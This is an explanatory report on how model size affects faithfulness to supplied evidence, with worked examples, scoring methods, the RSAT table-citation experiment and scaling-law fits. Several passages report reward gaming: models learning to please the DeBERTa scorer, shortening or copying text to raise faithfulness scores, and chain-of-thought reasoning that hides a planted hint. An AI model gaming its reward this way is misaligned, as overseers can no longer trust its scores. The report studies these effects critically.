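# Model size and faithfulness to supplied evidence: what scaling studies show and why gains may level off

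## What faithfulness to evidence means and how model sizes are compared

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often ask one to work from material they supply, such as a contract to summarise, a spreadsheet to describe, or a few passages from a search engine. This is called grounded generation, and its output is faithful to the degree that the supplied evidence supports the claims in it. Models range from a few hundred million parameters to hundreds of billions, and the larger ones cost more to run. Larger models do better on most tests of language and reasoning, and several studies report that they also keep closer to the evidence, but that the gains shrink somewhere between 3 and 12 billion parameters. The meaning of such a finding depends on how the researchers defined faithfulness and what they counted as a step in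 size.

### A worked example

Suppose a user gives a model this table and asks for a short description.

| Mountain | Height (m) | First ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Mont Blanc | 4,806 | 1786 |
| Matterhorn | 4,478 | 1865 |
| Eiger | 3,967 | 1885 |

The model writes: "Mont Blanc is the highest of the three. Climbers first reached the top of the Matterhorn in 1865 and of the Eiger in 1885. The Eiger is in Switzerland." That makes four claims. The table supports the first three, the first of them by a comparison of heights. It has no column for countries, so it doesn't support the fourth. Three supported claims out of four give a faithfulness score of 0.75.

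The fourth claim is true, since the Eiger is in Switzerland, but it is unfaithful to the table. The third claim is faithful but false. Climbers first reached the top of the Eiger in 1858, but the table has two digits of that year swapped, and the model copied the error. If the model had written 1858 from memory, the claim would have been true but unfaithful.

The distinction between faithfulness and factuality goes back to work on summarisation by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers took the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words synonyms. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a handy test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence passes if an ordinary reader would agree with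 it after "According to the source" is added to the front. "According to the table, climbers first reached the top of the Eiger in 1885" passes if the table gives that date, whether or not the date is right. Rashkin and colleagues applied the test to tables, articles and conversations.

A claim can fail because the evidence contradicts it or because the evidence doesn't contain the relevant fact. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark both kinds of failure in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Some of the summaries were written by older neural systems and some by journalists. More than 70% contained some unsupported text, mostly added material, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. True additions like the Swiss one were uncommon, though systems that started from pre-trained models produced a higher share of them. Maynez and colleagues accepted a true addition if it improved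 the summary, but it fails a strict measure of faithfulness.

It is hard to decide how strictly to judge faithfulness, because nearly every reading of a text draws on some outside knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a golf report which mentions that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary which says he won the Masters six times. The summary seems unsupported unless the reader knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket. Ding and colleagues put sentences that are supported only with outside knowledge in a separate category, which held about 9% of the machine-written sentences they examined. Two studies can report quite different levels of faithfulness for the same model if one counts such sentences as faithful and the other does not.

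The unit of scoring matters at least as much. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fails a whole response if a single informative claim lacks support, so the mountain answer would score 0 instead of 0.75. The hallucination rate, the share of outputs with at least one unsupported claim, is also all-or-nothing. With this kind of scoring, a small improvement in the accuracy of individual claims can produce a large improvement in the score for whole responses. If each claim in a ten-claim answer has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, about 60% of answers will have no unsupported claims. If the chance rises to 98%, about 82% will.

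None of these scores measures completeness. A model that wrote only "Mont Blanc is the highest of the three" would score 1.0. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured this problem using descriptions of Formula 1 races, where the timing data provide a full list of the facts an explanation should contain. Among six large commercial and open models writing in Portuguese, the one with the highest share of supported claims (0.89) stated only 46% of the relevant facts, and it ranked last when coverage was given equal weight. Some researchers therefore include coverage in the definition. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (2023), a response counts as grounded only if it uses all the necessary knowledge in the context and adds none from elsewhere. This report uses "faithfulness" for only the second condition, adding nothing from elsewhere, and treats coverage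 as a separate quantity, which is worth checking whenever a model's score rises while its answers get shorter.

### The other meaning of the word

Researchers who study chain-of-thought reasoning, the working that many models write out before they answer, also use the word "faithfulness", but for whether that working reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) lists both uses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls them input faithfulness and reasoning faithfulness, and says that many researchers confuse them.

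Evidence can easily support an explanation that played no part in producing the model's answer. For example, a model asked which of the three mountains was climbed first might write that the table gives 1786 for Mont Blanc, the earliest date, and answer "Mont Blanc". The table supports the whole explanation, but the model might have given the same answer without the table or any written reasoning, in which case the explanation didn't help produce it.

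Studies of how model size affects reasoning faithfulness have conflicting results. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that larger models reasoned less faithfully on most of the tasks tested. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, report that the measure behind that result peaked at 13B parameters and mostly tracked accuracy after correction for models' preference for certain answer letters. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in exam questions and checked whether 12 models acknowledged using them. Model size explained about 7% of the variation in how often they did. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, made one step false in a model's own reasoning on a puzzle about swapped boxes. The answer followed the false step 16–18%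 of the time in the smallest Qwen3 models and 97–100% in the 14B ones.

Xin's curve does not support the claim about grounded generation, though a reader could easily think it does because the curve rises steeply and then flattens at a few billion parameters. These studies test whether an answer depends on the model's own reasoning, or whether that reasoning discloses a hint. None of them checks claims against a document that a user supplied, so they are no evidence either way about whether larger models are more faithful to such documents.

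### Parameters, tokens and training

Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The figure in a model's name is a rounded count of them, and people differ in what they count. Xin leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every piece of text the model can read. By that count, Gemma 3 1B has 0.70 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 1B has 0.97 billion. Some models also use only part of the network for each piece of text. One of Young's models has 117 billion parameters in total but only 5.1 billion active at a time, so it could go at either end of a size chart, depending on which count is used.

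Those pieces of text are tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the full set it can use. Qwen 2.5's vocabulary has about 151,000 entries, Llama 3's about 128,000 and Gemma 3's about 262,000. Some researchers suspect that a larger vocabulary helps with structured evidence such as tables.

Bentham and colleagues use "model family" to mean a set of models that "range in parameter count, but share similar pretraining procedures". The members usually share a tokenizer as well. Because their pretraining procedures are similar but not necessarily identical, the models may differ in more than parameter count.

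In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. It also gains parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its weights without seeing any evidence. Researchers measure this knowledge by asking questions with no passage attached. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), Qwen 2.5 models answered 9.0% of such questions correctly at 1.5B, 13.6% at 3B and 18.5% at 7B. This growth complicates any comparison of model sizes, because a larger model can answer more questions from memory, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that it used the passage. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* addresses this by altering well-known facts in the supplied text, so that memory and evidence point to different answers.

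As Jacovi and colleagues note, next-token prediction rewards plausible text and does not directly train a model to stay within a given document. Two later stages of training can do so. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) uses the two in sequence to teach models to cite table cells. The model first learns the format from 1,000 example solutions written by a stronger model. It then writes eight attempts at each new question, and each attempt's grade is compared with the average for its group. Part of the grade is a faithfulness score, so this second stage trains the model directly for faithfulness.

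### How researchers score faithfulness

An entailment scorer is a classifier, usually much smaller than the model under test, that estimates how likely one text is to support another. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy join the contents of the cited cells into a string, use the classifier to estimate how likely that string is to support the reasoning step that cites them, and average the probabilities over all steps. A step without citations gets zero. An average of 0.75 differs in meaning from the 0.75 in the mountain example, because it could come from three steps scored near 1 and one near 0, or from four steps scored around 0.75. Such scorers became popular partly because Maynez and colleagues found that entailment matched human judgments of faithfulness better than measures of word overlap did.

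Another option is to prompt a second language model to act as judge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses typical instructions, which give the judge a document and one sentence from a summary and tell it to return 1 if the document supports every factual claim in the sentence, and 0 if it does not or if the judge is in doubt. Models tend to favour their own output, so Jacovi and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three judges from different companies. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which updates their test, uses two newer judges, chosen by comparing them with human ratings of 320 responses. This favouritism does not always appear. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), two rival judges ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first for fewest unfaithful responses, while it ranked itself second.

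Exact match is easier to compute but cruder. A program strips capitals, articles and punctuation from the answer and checks whether the result matches a reference answer. It marks correct answers wrong if they are wordy or phrased differently. It also measures correctness, which only sometimes indicates faithfulness. If the reference answer for the Eiger came from an encyclopaedia, the model that copied 1885 from the table would fail and the one that ignored the table would pass.

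Researchers use human annotation as the standard for checking the other methods. It is slow, and the green jacket example shows why careful people disagree. Ding and colleagues had two graduate students label each sentence, required them to cite web pages for any outside knowledge, and had them recheck any label that one of five language models disagreed with. All four methods make errors, and they may misjudge small and large models at different rates.

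### Gains per parameter and gains per doubling

Take an invented family whose faithfulness scores go up by 0.10 at each doubling of size.

| Size | Score | Gain over previous size | Gain per added billion | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| 2B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 4B | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 33% |
| 8B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 50% |

Someone who plots the score against the number of parameters sees a curve that bends over, and will report diminishing returns. Plotted against doublings (a logarithmic axis, the usual choice in scaling research), the same scores form a straight line with no slowdown at all. And someone who cares about the errors that remain would say that returns are growing. With size $N$ in billions, the line is

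$$S(N) = 0.60 + 0.10\,\log_2 N,$$

and its slope per added billion is about $0.144/N$, which halves at every doubling by arithmetic alone. A report of diminishing returns per parameter is therefore compatible with perfectly steady progress. Shrinking gains per doubling would be more interesting, though even they need care. This line reaches 1.0 at 16B and cannot continue, so any score with a maximum has to flatten eventually, whatever is happening inside the model.

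The model sizes that companies release are also unevenly spaced, which can mislead comparisons. Llama 3 comes at 1B, 3B and 8B, steps of about 1.6 and 1.4 doublings. On the invented line, those steps would bring gains of 0.16 and then 0.14, an apparent slowdown. Qwen 2.5 comes at 1.5B, 3B and 7B, and would gain 0.10 and then 0.12 on the same line, an apparent acceleration. With three sizes per family, a small change in the gain from one step to the next may reflect only the spacing.

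### Two comparisons and what they leave open

Most of the evidence comes from models with downloadable weights, since a study of size needs several sizes of one model. Bentham and colleagues could not repeat Lanham's work on Anthropic's models because they had access to only one size. The available models allow two kinds of comparison.

Comparing sizes within a family holds the tokenizer fixed and much of the training recipe roughly fixed, but often not the amount of training text. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the 1B model on 2 trillion tokens, the 4B on 4 trillion, the 12B on 12 trillion and the 27B on 14 trillion. Going from 4B to 12B triples both the parameters and the training text, so a gain at that step could come from either. Going from 12B to 27B more than doubles the parameters but adds only a sixth more text, so a smaller gain there could reflect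 a shortage of extra training rather than a limit of size. Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because, by Xin's account, every size was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The "Llama 3" series in Xin's study and others combines 1B and 3B models from release 3.2 with an 8B model from release 3.1.

The alternative is to compare models from different families at one size. This holds the parameter count only roughly fixed, as the two "1B" models above show. Everything else can vary, including the choice and quantity of pre-training text, the vocabulary, the network design, and the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a 3B Qwen model is more faithful than a 3B Llama model, the comparison shows that something other than size matters, but not which difference is responsible. Finding that out would require training models that differ in only one of these ways.

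## A controlled training experiment on two model families

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran a partial version of such an experiment in *RSAT*, published in May 2026. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B) and three of Llama 3 (1B, 3B and 8B) to answer questions about tables while citing the cells behind each step of reasoning. The models' earlier training still differed, but every size got the same task, examples and reward, unlike in a comparison of models as released.

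### From examples to rewards

The questions came from three public collections. WikiTableQuestions (WTQ) contains questions with short answers, FeTaQA contains questions answered in free prose, and TabFact contains statements to be judged true or false against a table. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy prompted Claude Opus 4.5, a large commercial model, to write 1,000 example solutions. Each solution had three or four reasoning steps, and each step cited one to four cells by row and column number. A program then checked that the output was valid JSON (a standard format for structured data), that the cited cells existed, and that the number of steps was correct. It did not check whether the cells supported the steps, so an example could pass even if it cited the wrong cells.

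The six models first went through supervised fine-tuning on these examples, after which they produced the right format about 99% of the time, but their faithfulness score averaged only 0.224. Each model then went through reinforcement learning on 500 questions, with eight attempts at each question, producing 4,000 graded attempts over 250 updates.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt's grade with the group's average, so a model learns nothing from a question when all eight attempts get the same grade. A small model that rarely cites the right cell has few successes to learn from and may improve slowly, even if it could master the task with more training. All six models got the same 250 updates, so a low final score could mean that a model had reached the limit of what it could learn or that it was learning slowly.

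### What the reward measured

The grade for each attempt is a weighted sum of four parts:

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{ans}} + w_2 R_{\text{cite}} + w_3 R_{\text{faith}} + w_4 R_{\text{pars}}.$$

$R_{\text{ans}}$ is an F1 score for the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. It combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. $R_{\text{cite}}$ is the share of cited cells that exist in the table. $R_{\text{pars}}$, for parsimony, discourages the model from citing more cells than it needs. A step scores 1 if it cites up to three cells and loses 0.2 for each further cell, reaching 0 at eight.

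The faithfulness part is the average entailment probability from the previous section:

$$R_{\text{faith}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{\text{entail}}(e_k, s_k),$$

where $K$ is the number of reasoning steps, $s_k$ is the text of a step, and $e_k$ is the joined contents of its cited cells. The scorer behind $P_{\text{entail}}$ is a version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model. A step without citations, which scores zero here, still gets full marks for parsimony.

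Suppose the question about the earlier table of mountains is which mountain was climbed first and when. A model might write two steps. The first, "Climbers first reached the top of Mont Blanc in 1786", cites two cells, so the scorer receives "Mont Blanc 1786" as evidence. The second, "That is earlier than the dates for the Matterhorn and the Eiger", cites five cells, so the scorer receives two names and three years. If the scorer returns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the faithfulness part is 0.6. All seven citations are valid, so the citation part is 1. The parsimony part is 0.8, the average of 1 for the first step and 0.6 for the second. If the model then answers "Mont Blanc in 1786" and the reference is "Mont Blanc 1786", the answer part is about 0.86.

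The strings contain no column headings, so nothing in "Mont Blanc 1786" indicates that 1786 is the year of a first ascent, and a strict reader could say that the string doesn't support the step. The Hugging Face page for *nli-deberta-v3-base*, the classifier used in the reward, lists SNLI and MultiNLI as its training data, and both are collections of English sentence pairs. The score therefore depends partly on how a classifier trained on sentences handles fragments of tables.

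### Scores by size

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy then tested each model on 500 questions from the same three collections, with the same scorer. They interpret the results as diminishing returns to size, with Qwen close to its ceiling by 3B. They suggest that vocabulary and pre-training data explain Qwen's lead. The last two columns below divide each gain by the number of parameters added and by the number of doublings.

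| Step in size | Faithfulness | Gain | Gain per added billion | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B to 3B | 0.847 to 0.946 | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.099 |
| Qwen 3B to 7B | 0.946 to 0.977 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| Llama 1B to 3B | 0.480 to 0.735 | 0.255 | 0.128 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3B to 8B | 0.735 to 0.972 | 0.237 | 0.047 | 0.167 |

The gain from each added billion parameters shrinks in both families, as it did in the invented family with steady gains. Qwen's gain per doubling falls to a quarter of what it was, while Llama's stays at about 0.16 to 0.17. The evidence for diminishing returns per doubling therefore comes from three Qwen models.

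If Qwen had kept gaining 0.099 per doubling after 3B, the 7B model would have scored 1.07 on a scale that stops at 1. Its gains had to slow, even if the 7B model had been much better at using tables. Llama was further below the maximum at 3B and nearly reached it in the next step, so a further doubling would also have to bring a much smaller gain. On a log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near the top, Llama's second step is easily the larger of its two.

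The results also show no clear model size at which gains level off. Qwen's scores flatten after 3B, while Llama's still rise steeply from 3B to 8B. The two families end at nearly the same score, 0.977 and 0.972, which looks more like a limit of the score or the task than a model size beyond which gains stop.

The Qwen slowdown is probably not due to the choice of the 500 test questions. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average over 500 questions is at most about 0.02, and about 0.01 for scores as high as Qwen 3B's. The fall in Qwen's gain per doubling is therefore roughly three standard errors. For Llama, the change between the two steps has a standard error of about 0.03, so its gain per doubling, though it appears to hold steady, could have risen or fallen by 0.05 undetected. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, which may well be larger.

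Qwen leads Llama by a wide margin at the small sizes, but the smallest models are not an even match because Qwen's has 1.5 billion parameters and Llama's has 1 billion. On Llama's own trend, going from 1B to 1.5B would add about 0.09, a quarter of the 0.367 gap. The 3B models are a fairer comparison, and Qwen leads by 0.211 there. At 7B and 8B, its lead is only 0.005, too small to distinguish from zero given the uncertainty.

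### Removing parts of the reward

In a further experiment, an ablation, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy retrained the largest model in each family with one part of the reward missing.

| Reward | Qwen 7B faithfulness | Qwen 7B answer F1 | Llama 8B faithfulness | Llama 8B answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 0.977 | 0.619 | 0.972 | 0.647 |
| Without faithfulness | 0.117 | 0.635 | 0.031 | 0.638 |
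| Without parsimony | 0.952 | 0.612 | 0.899 | 0.626 |
| Without citation validity | 0.934 | 0.605 | 0.938 | 0.617 |

Removing the faithfulness reward lowers the faithfulness score by 0.860 for Qwen 7B and 0.941 for Llama 8B. Going from the largest model to the smallest lowers it by 0.130 for Qwen and 0.492 for Llama. The training objective therefore affects the score much more than model size does. A 1B Llama trained with the faithfulness reward scores fifteen times as high as an 8B Llama trained on only the other three parts of the reward.

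The ablated models still gave about equally good answers in the right format and cited a modest number of real cells, but those cells had little to do with the steps citing them. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy call the citations "essentially *random*", and elsewhere guess that random citation would score about 0.22, the average after supervised fine-tuning. The two statements don't fit together well, because the ablated models scored far below 0.22. A possible reason for the gap is that fine-tuned models cite more cells per step and so are more likely to include a relevant one. In the one pair of outputs that *RSAT* prints, the fine-tuned Qwen 7B cites 15 cells in a single step, and the same model after reinforcement learning cites one cell per step. Both versions get the date range in the answer slightly wrong.

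Part of the ablation result is unsurprising, because a model trained to score well with a particular scorer will get higher scores from it than a model trained without that reward. It is less obvious that rewarding correct answers would not also produce faithful citations, but two other studies support this finding. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that GRPO with rewards for final answers alone made small models' reasoning less faithful to the supplied text, even where the answers were correct. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a version that other researchers had trained on table questions by rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on WTQ rose from 43% to 76%, while the share of responses that misquoted the table or left out a needed part of it went from 17.6% to 19.3%.

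### Citations added after the answer

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also tried asking for citations after the answer. The model first answered the question with free-form reasoning, and a second prompt then told it to match that reasoning to cells and return the result as JSON. On average, only 12.7% of outputs were in a usable format, though the study gives 12.0% elsewhere. The smallest model in each family did best. From smallest to largest, the rates were 24.4%, 0.4% and 14.0% for Qwen, and 19.8%, 9.0% and 4.0% for Llama.

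*RSAT* attributes this to small models lacking the "working memory" to go back over a table and attach citations to finished text. The figures don't really show that, because between 76% and nearly 100% of the outputs were empty or not JSON, so the experiment seldom tested whether a model could find the right cells. It also appears to compare models that had seen 1,000 examples of the required format with models that had only a prompt. Fine-tuning on some examples of the second pass would have made the test fairer.

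Citing afterwards can work with stronger systems. Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2026), in *TraceBack*, split the task among several prompts to GPT-4o, a large commercial model. One prompt picks the relevant columns, another filters the rows, and later ones break the question into parts and match each part to cells. On FeTaQA, 94% of the rows it cited were correct, and it found 93% of the rows it should have cited. For attribution more generally, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found that citing afterwards covered more of the answer with competitive correctness, while citing during writing favoured precision. The *RSAT* result is best read as specific to small models and an unfamiliar output format.

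### One scorer for training and testing

The most serious weakness of *RSAT* is that it used the DeBERTa scorer both to provide the training reward and to score the test outputs. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge that a model may therefore have learned to write text that DeBERTa scores highly. They report no human check of the scores.

An older experiment shows how much this can matter. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarise BBC articles, using the same entailment classifier for the reward and in the evaluation. For their 11B model, the share of summaries that passed the classifier rose from 64% to 95%. On a sample of 100 articles, human raters accepted only 27% of the summaries before reinforcement learning and 57% after it.

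Both measures rose by about 30 points, so the improvement was real, but the classifier's scores were far too high. They suggested that the model was near its ceiling, when raters still rejected more than two summaries in five. Most of the rejected summaries contained small additions, such as a name, a number or a job title that the article didn't give, and the classifier failed to flag most of them. Tables are shorter than news articles and may be easier to judge, but a score of 0.977 from DeBERTa could be too high for the same reason. If so, Qwen's plateau would mark the point where DeBERTa stops detecting errors.

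Roit and colleagues also had raters judge summaries from two model sizes, which *RSAT* did not. With a version of the training that held models closer to their starting point, raters accepted 38.3% of summaries from a 220M model and 39.0% from an 11B model. The fifty-fold increase in parameters brought no visible gain in faithfulness, though each figure has a margin of 5.5 points, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. When Roit and colleagues trained three sizes with identical settings, however, the 220M model raised its classifier score by cutting its summaries to about half the length of the references, while the length of the 770M and 11B models' summaries barely changed.

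Models can also score well on faithfulness by copying the source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that models exploit faithfulness rewards this way in long answers written from retrieved text, and that common defences shift the problem without solving it. In *RSAT*, a step that only repeats its one cited cell should score very well. Training did shorten the outputs, and some models ended up writing a single reasoning step per answer.

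Entailment scoring may still work for tables. *TabFaith*, listed in the same SurgeLLM workshop programme as *RSAT*, uses a metric that applies entailment to individual cells and correlates at 0.94 with human judgments of table summaries. The *RSAT* scorer has not been checked against human judgments. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy propose a human evaluation of 50 to 100 examples, which would show whether 0.97 is far too high but would be too small to confirm a difference of 0.03 between two model sizes.

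### Other differences between the runs

The training differed slightly across sizes. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices determines how much the training can change. During reinforcement learning, the rank was 16 for models up to 3B and 32 for the 7B and 8B models. During supervised fine-tuning, it was 32 and 64, respectively. The largest model in each family therefore had a higher adapter rank than the next smaller one. The two largest Llama models also came from different releases. Either difference could have helped or hurt the 8B model, and so affected the apparently steady gain per doubling.

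The smallest Llama may not have finished learning. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy report the entropy of each model's outputs at the end of training, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible outputs. It was 0.197 for Llama 1B, 0.056 for Llama 3B and 0.033 for Llama 8B. More training might have raised the 1B model's score and flattened Llama's curve.

The study reports one run for each model. Reinforcement learning can give different results when only the random seed changes, and with three points per family, that variation can't be separated from an effect of size. Repeating the runs would have taken little compute, because all the training and testing, including ablations, took 36.8 hours on a single GPU. The test questions also came from the same collections as the training questions, so the scores don't show how the models would do with other material, such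 as hospital records or company accounts.

### The same question with a different judge

Yang and colleagues provide a partial check, since they tested several sizes of Qwen3 on WTQ without training them and without DeBERTa. Their judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another large commercial model, which was given the table, the response and the correct answer. It checked for wrong citations of table content and for missing rows or values that the question required. Manual inspection found its judgments correct 92.67% of the time. A response fails if it contains a single error, and because omissions count as errors, the measure mixes faithfulness with coverage.

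Yang and colleagues found errors in 35.5% of responses from Qwen3 at 1.7B, 16.2% at 4B and 14.0% at 8B. The error rate fell by about 16 percentage points per doubling of model size on the first step and 2 points on the second. The second drop is small enough that the judge's mistakes could matter, but the contrast between the steps is large. The slowdown is also harder to attribute to a floor in the measure, because gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, made errors in only 5.7% of responses on the same test, which shows that the Qwen3 models still had plenty of room to improve.

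## Scaling curves fitted to models that turn data into text

Three model sizes per family are enough to show that gains shrink, but not to determine the shape of the curve. Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, used up to eight sizes per family and fitted two candidate curves to the results. They found that inconsistency with the data decays exponentially as models get larger, falling quickly and then settling at a steady level. "Scales exponentially" in the title refers to this decay, not to rapid growth.

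### Nineteen models and five datasets

Data-to-text generation means turning structured data into a sentence or two of prose, as in the earlier mountain table example. Mahapatra and colleagues chose five public datasets. E2E has about 37,000 restaurant descriptions and ViGGO has about 7,000 texts on video games, each paired with a list of attributes and values. WebNLG (about 38,000 samples) and DART (nearly 70,000) pair texts with facts written like "Eiger, height, 3,967 m". WikiTableText has about 13,000 examples drawn from Wikipedia tables. The texts are short, averaging 14 words in ViGGO and 34 in DART.

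Mahapatra and colleagues used three model families with downloadable weights: eight sizes of Pythia (70M to 12B), six of OPT (130M to 13B) and five of BLOOM (560M to 7B). They fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset with QLoRA, a version of the LoRA method used in *RSAT* that also stores the frozen weights at low precision to save memory. The adapter rank was 16 at every size, so the largest models did not have the advantage in rank that they had in *RSAT*.

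Pythia is especially well suited to studying size because all its models were pre-trained on the same text in the same order. A difference between two Pythia sizes therefore can't come from the larger model having seen more text, as it could with Gemma 3. However, the 12B model had about 1/170 as much text per parameter as the 70M model, so a plateau among the largest Pythia models could still reflect a shortage of text.

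Four automatic metrics scored the outputs for consistency with the data, from 0 to 1, and inconsistency is 1 minus that score. SummaC-Conv relies on entailment, QAFactEval generates questions and checks the answers, and AlignScore and UniEval-Fact are evaluators trained in other ways. The main results use nucleus sampling, which picks each token at random from the most probable candidates. With greedy and beam decoding, which favour the most likely text, inconsistency sometimes rose with model size on E2E and ViGGO.

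### The power law and the exponential

Most research on scaling describes a model's prediction error with a power law. Mahapatra and colleagues compared a power law for inconsistency with an exponential:

$$f_{\text{pow}}(x) = A x^{\alpha} + B, \qquad f_{\text{exp}}(x) = C e^{\beta x} + D.$$

Here $x$ is model size, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are negative if errors fall with size. The constants $B$ and $D$ are the levels at which errors stop falling. If $D$ is 0.2, no model in the family will have an error below 0.2 under this law. The other term is the removable error, which more parameters can eliminate.

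The constant may come from the reference texts or the metric rather than from a limit of the models themselves. Mahapatra and Garain (2025), in *A comprehensive study on factual consistency in LLMs for data-to-text generation*, found that models are typically less consistent when the reference texts differ in meaning from the data. A model of any size fine-tuned on such references learns to depart from the data. A metric that gives a perfectly faithful sentence 0.9 instead of 1 also adds 0.1 to the constant.

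Under the power law, each doubling of model size removes the same share of the remaining removable error. With $\alpha = -0.5$, that share is 29%, both from 1B to 2B parameters and from 10B to 20B. Under the exponential, each added billion parameters removes the same share. With $\beta = -1$, going from 1B to 2B removes 63% of the remaining removable error, from 2B to 4B 86%, and from 4B to 8B 98%. The choice of law therefore matters for any claim that gains level off at a particular number of parameters, because only the exponential has a characteristic size by which nearly all the removable error is gone.

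### How the researchers compared the two laws

Mahapatra and colleagues compared the curves in three stages. They measured predictive performance with five-fold cross-validation, fitting a curve to about four fifths of the data points, predicting the rest, and repeating this until every point had been held out once. They report the held-out error as a Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors below 1. For Pythia on WikiTableText, scored with SummaC-Conv, the loss was 0.00012 for the exponential and 0.022 for the power law. These losses correspond to typical errors of about 0.015 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

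They assessed goodness of fit with an F-test, which checks whether a curve fits the points significantly better than a flat line at their average. Any curve that follows a clear trend should pass, so passing only modestly supports a particular shape.

If both laws passed, the last step was Vuong's test. It takes each data point and computes how much more probable the observed value is under one law than under the other, as a difference $d$ of log-likelihoods. The test statistic is

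$$V = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar{d}}{s_d},$$

where $n$ is the number of points, $\bar{d}$ the average difference and $s_d$ its standard deviation. A law wins if its advantage is large compared with how much the advantage varies from point to point. Mahapatra and colleagues set a strict threshold of $p < 0.005$.

### Where the exponential won

Three model families, five datasets and four metrics make 60 combinations, 20 per family. The exponential law did better than the power law in all 20 for Pythia and in nearly all for OPT, though the power law did better for OPT on ViGGO with AlignScore. The results are weakest for BLOOM, where both laws passed the goodness-of-fit test in only 5 of 20 combinations. The exponential law did better in four of those five, and the power law in one (WikiTableText with UniEval-Fact).

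Mahapatra and colleagues treat BLOOM as an outlier and attribute this to its small number of models. The F-test is harder to pass with fewer models. If it treats each law as a straight line after a log transformation, as they describe, a curve must explain about 77% of the variance to pass with BLOOM's five models, but only 50% with Pythia's eight. BLOOM's failures are therefore only weak evidence against the exponential.

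The wins for Pythia and OPT are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. All 20 Pythia results come from the same eight base models, and the four metrics scored the same kind of output, so the results are far from independent. Vuong's test assumes that its statistic is normally distributed, which is a reliable approximation only in large samples. The test also compares the laws on the points used to fit them. For OPT on DART with AlignScore, it selected the exponential even though the power law's held-out loss was 18 times lower.

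For OPT on WikiTableText with AlignScore, the held-out loss was 64 for the power law and 2,820 for the exponential, although inconsistency can't exceed 1. With so few model sizes, leaving one or two out of the fit can evidently distort the whole curve. The exponential was also judged better for this combination, despite its higher held-out loss.

The published tables also seem to contain a copying error. The exponential's held-out losses for Pythia on DART, ViGGO, WebNLG and WikiTableText are identical to three digits under AlignScore and QAFactEval. Two different metrics would be very unlikely to produce the same losses on all four datasets, so the figures listed for one metric probably belong to the other.

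The exponential may also fit better than the power law only because of the smallest models. Power laws rise steeply as size approaches zero. With $\alpha = -0.5$, the removable error of a 70M model is nearly four times that of a 1B model, while with an exponential and $\beta = -1$ it is about two and a half times. Three of the eight Pythia models are smaller than 0.5B. If their scores are all similarly bad, the exponential will fit better for that reason alone, and the better fit would be little evidence of what happens above 3B.

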